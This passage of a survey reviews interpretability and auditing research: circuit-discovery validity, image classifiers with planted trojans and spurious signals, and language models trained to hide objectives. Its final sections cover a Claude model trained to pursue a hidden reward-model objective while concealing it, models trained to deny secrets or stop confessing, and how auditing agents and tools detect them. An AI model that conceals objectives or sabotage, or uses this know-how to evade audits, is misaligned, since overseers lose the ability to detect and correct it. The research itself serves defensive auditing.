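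Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to compute that as well as which name to output. Mean ablation supplies that information. A claim about a circuit's faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless it states the ablation method.

Shi and colleagues put the indirect-object circuit through three demanding tests. The tests require that the circuit and the full model outscore each other equally often, that the model's performance without the circuit be unrelated to its original performance, and that the circuit have no superfluous connections. The circuit failed all three, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect. The tests can be passed, since two circuits that programmers had written directly into a model's weights passed all three. The indirect-object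 circuit was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, which is strong evidence that Wang and colleagues had found something real.

None of this shows that the heads are specific to the task. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit rates the claim "causally suggestive", partly because nobody had checked whether removing the 26 heads also damages unrelated abilities. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran this kind of check on newly extracted circuits for six tasks, including the indirect-object task, in five more recent models. Ablating a task's circuit usually did more harm than ablating random components of the same number and type. But with one discovery method, it lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did, and with a second method, by 5.4 points more. The circuits shared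 most of their large general-purpose components, so another task's circuit is a better control for specificity than a random set of components.

Their two discovery methods also broke one of Campbell and Fiske's rules, because the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's common set, compared with 89% for larger components under the same method.

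The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the prompts she uses. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and found a circuit that was faithful to both, while a circuit found on either task alone was not faithful to both. A researcher who unknowingly mixes two behaviours in her prompts could therefore report a single mechanism for both.

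### When several explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the tests for circuits can single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the first network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

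A network can compute the exclusive or of A and B in more than one way. It could work out "A or B" and "not both A and B", and require each to hold. It could also work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", and accept either. The two methods give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps, so the two accounts of what the network is doing conflict.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

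They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with the two algorithms above and looking for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms had matches that passed this test perfectly, 159 in total.

The problem was worse in slightly larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the count, possibly because it left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished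 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, though they think anyone who believes it doesn't should explain why. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a version of the problem in GPT-2. (The *Case Study* credits Méloux and colleagues with finding alternative circuits for the indirect-object task, but their paper did not study that task.) Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each answered every prompt correctly with the rest of the model set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, about as many as would be expected by chance. Without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches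 with different random starting points had only 20 connections in common.

Chen and colleagues say that such circuits are all active in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But their own figures leave some room for doubt. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, although more than 90% of the second circuit remained. The 96 connections the two circuits share may be essential. Alternatively, the second circuit may work only when the rest of the model is switched off, which would mean the model doesn't normally use it for the task.

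Another experiment in the same paper shows how testing parts one at a time can fail. Three connections were enough by themselves to get 86.7% of the answers right. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so each looked dispensable, but removing any two cut it to about 31%.

Circuits with different connections can perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five small language models on a single copying task, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found with only one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained other models to use two separate rules, to check that their procedure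 could detect a real difference, and it distinguished the rules. They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, as many studies do, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

An auditor can accept the kind of variety Makou and colleagues describe, because the interchangeable circuits support the same claim about what the model computes. The exclusive-or networks are more troubling because their rival explanations involve different algorithms.

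One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it allows people to predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The reply works for an auditor who wants to know what a model will do, provided she tests the predictions on new kinds of input, where explanations that gave the same predictions on the original prompts may give different ones. It works less well if she wants to report that a model lied because it had concluded nobody was watching. That is a claim about an intermediate step, and explanations that predict all the same lies can still include different intermediate steps.

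### Proposed rules for drawing conclusions

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose a formal definition of a valid interpretation in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They adapt an idea from program analysis, in which engineers reason about software using a simplified version of what it computes. Their axioms require an interpretation to approximate the network's computation compositionally, meaning that descriptions of the parts combine into a description of the whole. They applied the axioms to a well-known earlier study and to a network trained on 2-SAT, the logic problem of determining whether a list of "this or that" conditions can all hold at once.

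This requires more than faithfulness, because a circuit can give the right final answer even if the researcher has misdescribed its middle steps. However, it may not narrow the possible interpretations to one. In the exclusive-or network, the logic-gate readings also had to match the activations at each step, and a typical circuit still had hundreds of readings that did.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state their assumptions. A patching experiment supports a claim about a circuit only if the circuit includes every causal path, the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel path, and the chosen metric reflects the property of interest. Backup heads are a reason to doubt the first two assumptions. None of the ten interpretability papers they reviewed had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight wholly or partly presented a score,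 such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating it from the assumptions.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts are weak evidence about the whole field. In an extension to 30 papers, two coders also found no dedicated sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would rarely show up. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers had disclosed assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26. The proposal doesn't depend on these numbers. Lin and Liu ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, explain what would justify it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and state how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails.

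Hu and colleagues break the inference into smaller questions. A researcher should ask whether to study heads, neurons or some larger pattern, and whether the model uses the information found there. She should also ask what each part does with that information, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same in other conditions or in retrained models. At every stage, she should ask how much the answer depends on how she measures it.

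The distinction between causal relevance and causal role matters most for audits. If ablating a head stops a model from lying, the head is causally relevant, but its role is still unclear. It might represent the decision to deceive, or it might just copy a word the model needs for the lie. To tell these apart, the researcher has to work out what else each explanation predicts. A head that only copies words should also matter when the model uses the same words honestly.

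### Benchmarks with known circuits

Researchers could judge discovery methods more directly if they knew the right circuit in advance. Tracr, a 2023 tool, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), TracrBench extends this approach, and InterpBench supplies more realistic transformers with known circuits.

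Even when a model's program is known, which connections belong in the circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection appears necessary, but swapping in activations from another input leaves it intact, so the connection appears irrelevant. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit by swapping activations but scored the results against a circuit defined by zero ablation. Once Miller and colleagues matched the ablation method to the circuit definition, all three discovery methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

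*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ranks circuit discovery methods on a public leaderboard that remains open to new entries, and keeps part of its test data private. It scores the faithfulness of circuits over a range of sizes, so a high score shows that a method finds small, faithful circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition that used MIB. Chen and colleagues object that MIB's scoring, like comparison with a single known circuit, assumes there is one right answer to find.

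These benchmarks also test only whether a method finds the right components, not whether anyone explains them correctly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* introduces a benchmark for explanations written by AI agents, using circuits from InterpBench. Famous circuits would make a poor test because an agent may already have learned the correct explanation from published papers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, described the indirect-object circuit when asked, including the roles and numbers of particular heads.

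### From a circuit to an audit finding

Suppose an auditor ablates six attention heads, and the model then admits its sabotage in its final report. She concludes that these heads make the model conceal sabotage. She first needs to show that the effect is specific to them. If ablating six random heads, or six heads from the circuit for an unrelated task, also produces an admission, she may only have made the model worse at writing a consistent report. She should repeat the test with a different replacement value and give the results for each transcript as well as the average. Circuit methods mostly explain the choice of a single word, so she also needs to show that the heads affect the whole report and not just its first sentence.

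Next, she should run the search again with new prompts and random seeds. If it returns different heads each time, she can still make a claim about the computation they share, but not about those six. To claim that the heads represent an intention to conceal, she must rule out simpler roles, for example by checking that they have little effect when the model writes an honest report in the same style. She should also use the circuit to predict which new situations will lead the model to conceal something before testing them, as Wang and colleagues did with the repeated names.

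With those additions, the circuit could help confirm and explain a fault already observed. It would be much weaker evidence that a fault was absent or that removing the heads had fixed it. GPT-2 small still answered "Mary" after all its name mover heads were removed, so the auditor would have to keep testing the altered model's behaviour, including on prompts unlike those she used to find the heads.

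## Planted faults in image classifiers

Researchers who plant a fault in a network know what is wrong with it, so they can check whether a method, or a person using it, finds the fault. Some of the earliest audit-like studies of this kind, published between 2020 and 2023, used image classifiers. Many of the methods they tested now look dated, but their experiments showed that confirming a suspected fault is much easier than finding one nobody has mentioned.

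### A fault in the background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. To confirm that it had learned to use the background, they showed it skies and forests with no animals. It labelled 97% of them according to the background, with skies as birds and forests as dogs.

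The researchers compared maps from 15 saliency methods with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. The researchers also used a second ideal map, which weighted the first by the importance a method gave to the same background without the animal. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The second map is fairer in one way, since a network may use only parts of a background such as a sky. But it is partly built from the output being tested, and using it raised one method's score from 0.075 to 0.98. The results still suggest that most of the maps highlighted the background.

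The maps did not help detect another fault, mislabelled training pictures. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's map with its map from a network trained on the correct label. The two maps were similar for every method, with scores from 0.73 to 0.99.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For three saliency methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the faulty model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected other broken models more firmly, but mainly because the predictions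 were visibly wrong. They were less decisive when the predictions looked fine, which is when an auditor most needs the maps.

### Known and unknown signals

The researchers in the bird and dog experiment knew which fault to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether such methods help someone who doesn't. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays. The tag is a spurious signal, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the disease.

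The three planted signals were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The models estimated age group from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. In each faulty training set, the signal appeared only on images of one class, such as children before puberty.

A model trained on such images may not use the signal, so the researchers measure its reliance on the signal with a "spurious score". They add the signal to images that lack it and that the model does not assign to the chosen class. The score is the fraction of these images that the model then assigns to that class, so it is 0.9 if 180 of 200 switch. They count a model as faulty if it scores above 0.85, and as sound only if it scores below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

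With both kinds of model available, three measures compare their explanations:

| Measure | Explanation tested | Compared with | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model, image with the signal | An ideal explanation that marks only the signal | The method finds the signal when the image contains it |
| Cause for concern | Faulty model, ordinary image | Sound model, ordinary image | The method gives no warning |
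| False alarm | Sound model, image with the signal | Faulty model, image with the signal | The method makes a sound model look faulty |

The name of the middle measure is confusing, because a high value means that the auditor sees no cause for concern. A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the sound model's map with the ideal one. For hand X-rays, the saliency methods scored as follows:

| Measure | Tag: three gradient methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three gradient methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
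|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | | |

All four methods marked the tag when it was present, but none detected the blur well. The maps of the model without the fault also marked the tag, which that model ignores, so highlighting over a tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the known tag but also most prone to false alarms. This is consistent with its failure under weight randomisation, since a method that traces edges will outline a tag in any model.

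Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 supports this conclusion, but the scores for the other three methods are harder to interpret. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so the maps from faulty and sound models did differ. Interpreting that difference requires knowing how similar the maps of two sound models with different random seeds are, because if they also score about 0.37, the difference is just noise.

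For *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks for each planted signal, using pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network that produced it was faulty. On networks it hadn't seen, the classifier was right about 72% to 83% of the time from saliency maps, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 84% to 90% on images that lacked the signal but belonged to the class the signal went with. The maps can therefore contain evidence of a fault even when the signal is absent, although Cardozo and colleagues say that people often can't see it. Their classifier had also learned from 70 networks with exactly that fault, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar fault can't do. In *Auditing Visualizations*, however, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) found that visualisations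 could expose starkly abnormal models but did poorly on subtler ones, and often failed to identify the images that triggered the abnormal behaviour.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept the user chooses. The user trains a linear probe to separate images of the concept from other images, and TCAV checks whether moving activations in the probe's direction raises the score of a class. When the researchers tested the tag, the stripes and the blur as concepts, TCAV detected the first two but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly, so an auditor would have to suspect the tag before TCAV could detect it. Even then, she should check the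 concept direction, because *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that such probes often score well while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

Influence functions, the third type of method, estimate which training images most affected the model's error on a given test image. For all three planted signals, when the test image had the signal, training images with the same signal filled the top of the ranking. But this helps an auditor only if they happen to pick a test image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

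### What people decided

Similarity scores don't show what a person would do with an explanation, so Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training images, while a control condition showed only predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend deployment, again from 1 to 5. The medians were:

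| Shown with the predictions | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing more | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led the uninformed participants to reject the faulty model. Among the informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected it. Uninformed participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, a point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop a release.

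### Trojans and the search for a trigger

An auditor looking for an unknown fault may not have an image that triggers it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label almost any image "bullfrog". Four responded to a visual style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four responded to ordinary objects already in the photograph, such as a fork, which could make the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, while the objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

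The researchers first made the task easy by giving 16 saliency methods images that already contained the patches. They measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position and compared the result with that of an edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the classifier's output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

They then tested nine methods that don't need to be given a triggering image. These methods construct one by searching for pictures or patches that push the network towards the wrong answer. A thousand people looked at the results and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. People picked the right trigger no more than 50% of the time with any single method, and no method worked in general for the style triggers. People did best when shown the output of all nine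 methods together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

A public competition on the same benchmark produced better results. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry beat the previous best of 49%. Entrants also had to identify four secret object triggers by any method. Two of the five entries named all four, and 15 of the 20 guesses were right. One of the two perfect entries was TextCAVs, a relative of TCAV that builds a concept direction from a word instead of a set of example images. It tested thousands of words suggested by a language model and kept those to which the trojaned network was more sensitive than a clean one. This let it search for a fault without knowing the fault in advance, which addresses the weakness found in 2022, at least when a word can describe the fault and the auditor has a clean network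 for comparison. Style triggers remained hard to find.

### More favourable results since

Known signals have remained the easier case. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added tags, bright lines or a slanting obstruction to varying shares (0% to 100%) of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They scored each explanation by how many of the altered pixels it ranked in its top 10%, using only images where the alteration changed the diagnosis. SHAP, applied to whole regions of the image, did very well on tags but poorly on lines. Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable, had the best balance. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model relied on the signal. Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing model, but they did not test whether a doctor shown its maps would notice the fault.

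Automated experiments look more promising than maps for finding unknown faults. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 object detectors with planted faults, such as recognising a car best in a city. A language-model agent guesses what a detector relies on, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, and revises it if the pictures don't score as predicted. A judge model chose its descriptions over those of three rival methods about 60% of the time for strong faults. The agent found both attributes in four of five detectors that needed two together, but in only one of five where either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It also reported that YOLOv8, a widely used detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. The agent never reads activations, so its success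 is evidence in favour of black-box testing. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses a network's internals to flag concepts that a class depends on but that rarely appear with it. It demonstrates this on faults nobody planted, in classes such as "hummingbird", so the number of faults it missed is unknown.

### Designing a planted-fault study

These experiments suggest how to test any auditing tool, including those that researchers now try on language models with planted behaviours. The test has to include sound models, because a tool that flags every model as faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. Every question in the trojan surveys had a trigger to find, so the results don't measure how often people would see a trigger in a clean network. Li and colleagues likewise planted a preference in all 130 of their detectors. The test also needs more than a handful of sound models. If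 a tool raises no false alarms on 20 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The people using the tool must not know which models are faulty or what the fault is, and somebody else should choose the images they see. Otherwise the choice of images can reveal the answer, as it would with influence functions. Researchers should also test an informed group and report its results separately. If informed auditors succeed and uninformed ones fail, the tool is useful for confirming suspected faults but not for finding unknown ones. A third group, which has the models' predictions but not the tool, shows how much of the success comes from the tool.

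Finally, the study should record whether each tester would release the model or hold it back, as well as a score for the map. In the 2020 experiments, most maps highlighted the background, yet some testers still recommended the faulty model. A yes-or-no decision would be easier to interpret than a median rating of 3.

### Objections to these tests

Casper and colleagues accept the complaint that pasted tags and emoji triggers are artificial. They add that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, which may make the trojan easier to find than a real bug. If so, a tool's failure on the benchmark is stronger evidence than its success. Casper and colleagues, however, say it is unclear how strongly a failure counts against a tool, because the benchmark has only 12 trojans and uses a multiple-choice format.

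Saliency methods have also exposed faults that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) used explanations to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a tag in the photographs. Such discoveries prove that the methods sometimes work. Researchers can calculate a detection rate from planted faults, but not from these discoveries, because nobody knows how many similar faults went unnoticed.

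Another objection is that specialists might do better, since 52 of the 200 participants in the blinded study had no familiarity with machine learning. Adebayo and colleagues also suggest that participants in 2020 relied on predictions because they could recognise dog breeds themselves, and that people might pay more attention to maps in an unfamiliar field. There is some evidence that experts can use explanations well. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist looked for treatment devices and other confounders in synthetic X-rays made to explain a model's diagnoses. Three radiologists then found the same confounders in many of the real images. This confirms that the shortcuts were available in the data, but it does not show how often an expert would correctly reject a model. *Ensuring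 medical AI safety* (2025) adds that automated searches for odd explanations often still need such experts, because an unusual pattern may be a medically valid one that the model rarely needs.

Expertise won't help if the fault cannot appear on a map. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that saliency methods can miss a model's sensitivity to geometric transformations, which has no particular location in the image. The blur was a milder case because it had a location, but the maps still missed it. A study that plants only tags and patches would overstate how well these methods work, so it should also plant faults that the tool seems badly suited to find.

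## Planted behaviours in language models

Researchers can plant a fault in a language model and also train the model to deny it, which makes the fault harder to find. They usually test auditors on such a model in an auditing game, where one group plants the fault and a second group, which isn't told what the fault is, investigates the model and reports what is wrong with it.

### A model trained to please reward models

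In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known audit target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. The objective was to score highly with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding the reason. Auditors succeeded only if they found the objective behind these odd habits.

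Four teams audited the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The difference in access may explain the result, but so might a difference in skill, because only one team had limited access. The game also can't show how much interpretability contributed, because a team could find the invented study by searching the training data.

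### Agents in place of human teams

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) avoids this problem by using agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools. An agent can play the same game repeatedly, starting from scratch each time, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps by comparing the agent's success with and without it.

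Anthropic's investigator agent could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the reward-model game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

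Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning auditing games, but the two may have helped in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target model's own data, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may simply have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* likewise explains that the tools in earlier games worked by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour to the training data.

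Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore reran the game in 2026, with a newer auditor and with interpretability tools trained only on general text. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help agents, whatever other tools they had. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, search alone worked well and the natural-language autoencoder added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage.

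The researchers trained their autoencoders just before the model's midpoint, at the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. A real auditor would lack this advantage. Natural-language autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model described individual preferences but never mentioned reward models. The researchers also widened the marking rules so that a report could succeed with evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the 2025 rules had undervalued. This change is reasonable, but it and the new auditor mean that the 2025 and 2026 success rates cannot be compared.

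### Secrets that a model denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used simpler secrets that are easier to mark. One group of models hints at a secret word, such as "gold", as in the earlier test of activation oracles. Another model receives an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and follows the instruction without revealing it. Other models each answer questions as if the user were a particular gender, male or female, but deny knowing the user's gender.

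The auditor was a language model smaller than its target. It received one prompt, one reply and the output of any tool. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, and a judge model scored the closest of the five for similarity to the real instruction.

Three of the white-box tools turned activations into words the auditor could read. The logit lens applies the model's output step to an activation from a middle layer, which gives the words the model would produce if it stopped there. A similarity search lists the tokens whose vectors are closest to the activation. A sparse autoencoder supplies descriptions of the active features. Two black-box tools, prefilling and user sampling, did best. With prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next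 message instead of its own. This may avoid the model's training in secrecy, because that training applied to the assistant's side of the conversation.

These are the scores out of 100 when the prompt tried to make the model reveal its secret:

| Tool | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Similar tokens | 3 | 52 | 58 |
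| Autoencoder descriptions | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Prefilling | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| User sampling | 7 | 97 | 98 |

A different white-box tool performed best for each secret, and an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which one to trust. User sampling scored highest in all three columns. These prompts also put the white-box tools at a disadvantage, because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, and the secret may then be missing from the activations.

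On ordinary prompts, where the model gave a hint, the auditor named the word 42% of the time from the hint alone and 84% of the time with the logit lens. As a control, the researchers applied the lens to the original model, before its training on the secret, and success fell to 19%. The useful words therefore came from the planted secret, not from something the lens would show in any model. In an earlier draft, the training data contained too little unrelated text, which made the white-box tools unrealistically effective.

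Cywiński and colleagues used a single transcript for each guess, and they acknowledge that a person or a capable agent might extract the same secrets through a longer conversation. A tool's value depends on what an auditor can do without it, which AuditBench was designed to measure.

### How AuditBench works

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

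Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour, all from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted the behaviour in two ways:

- In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model called PRISM-4 had the behaviour. During the audit, the instructions tell every target that it is PRISM-4.

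Many of these models confessed when asked. In an earlier test by Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9% of prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using two methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on replies from which another model had removed any admission. The other, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it produced models that confessed less.

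The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it can only chat with the target model, and the researchers add tools to measure their effect. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a judge model marks any of the ten as correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target model and tool set, so each overall success rate is an average over 896 runs.

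Allowing the agent ten guesses makes the test easier, because an agent that had never interacted with the target could list familiar faults such as flattery, excessive agreement and self-promotion, and would sometimes be right. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by running the agent on the original Llama and marking its guesses against all 14 behaviours. Lucky guesses affect comparisons between tools less, because every version of the agent benefits from them.

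### Which tools helped

The agent's success over all 56 models varied widely with its tools:

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same with help: prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same with help: user sampling | 53.2% |
| The same with help: text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

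In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text, without any conversation format. None of the three black-box techniques helped when the agent had to think of its own inputs. In the versions "with help", which the researchers call scaffolded, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all on the target and returns the replies. Petri is an automated auditor that holds long test conversations. Honesty steering, a white-box tool, adds to the model's activations a direction associated with honest answers.

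The five white-box tools, which included activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and a second kind of steering, did best on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then supervised not to confess. The table shows their average success compared with the default agent's:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
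| Documents | Supervised | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | Changed by less than one point |
| Documents | KTO | Down by 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down by 3.8 points |

On that easiest group, scaffolded text completion, the best black-box tool, found the behaviour 86.6% of the time. White-box tools did better there than ordinary chat, but not better than scaffolded text completion. On the hardest group, with transcripts and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than no tool, and the best improved success by only 2.1 points.

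Averages can hide cases where a tool matters a great deal. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when a user discusses specific legislation. The default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14. Two black-box tools, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, each led to 15 successes, so an auditor with either one would not have needed the white-box tools here.

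The autoencoder's result may also be somewhat inflated, because this model was one of 12 that the researchers had set aside for developing their tools. They used those 12 to choose the threshold that determines which autoencoder features the agent sees. Six of the 14 models in the easiest group were also among the 12, so part of the white-box tools' gain in that group comes from models used to develop the tools.

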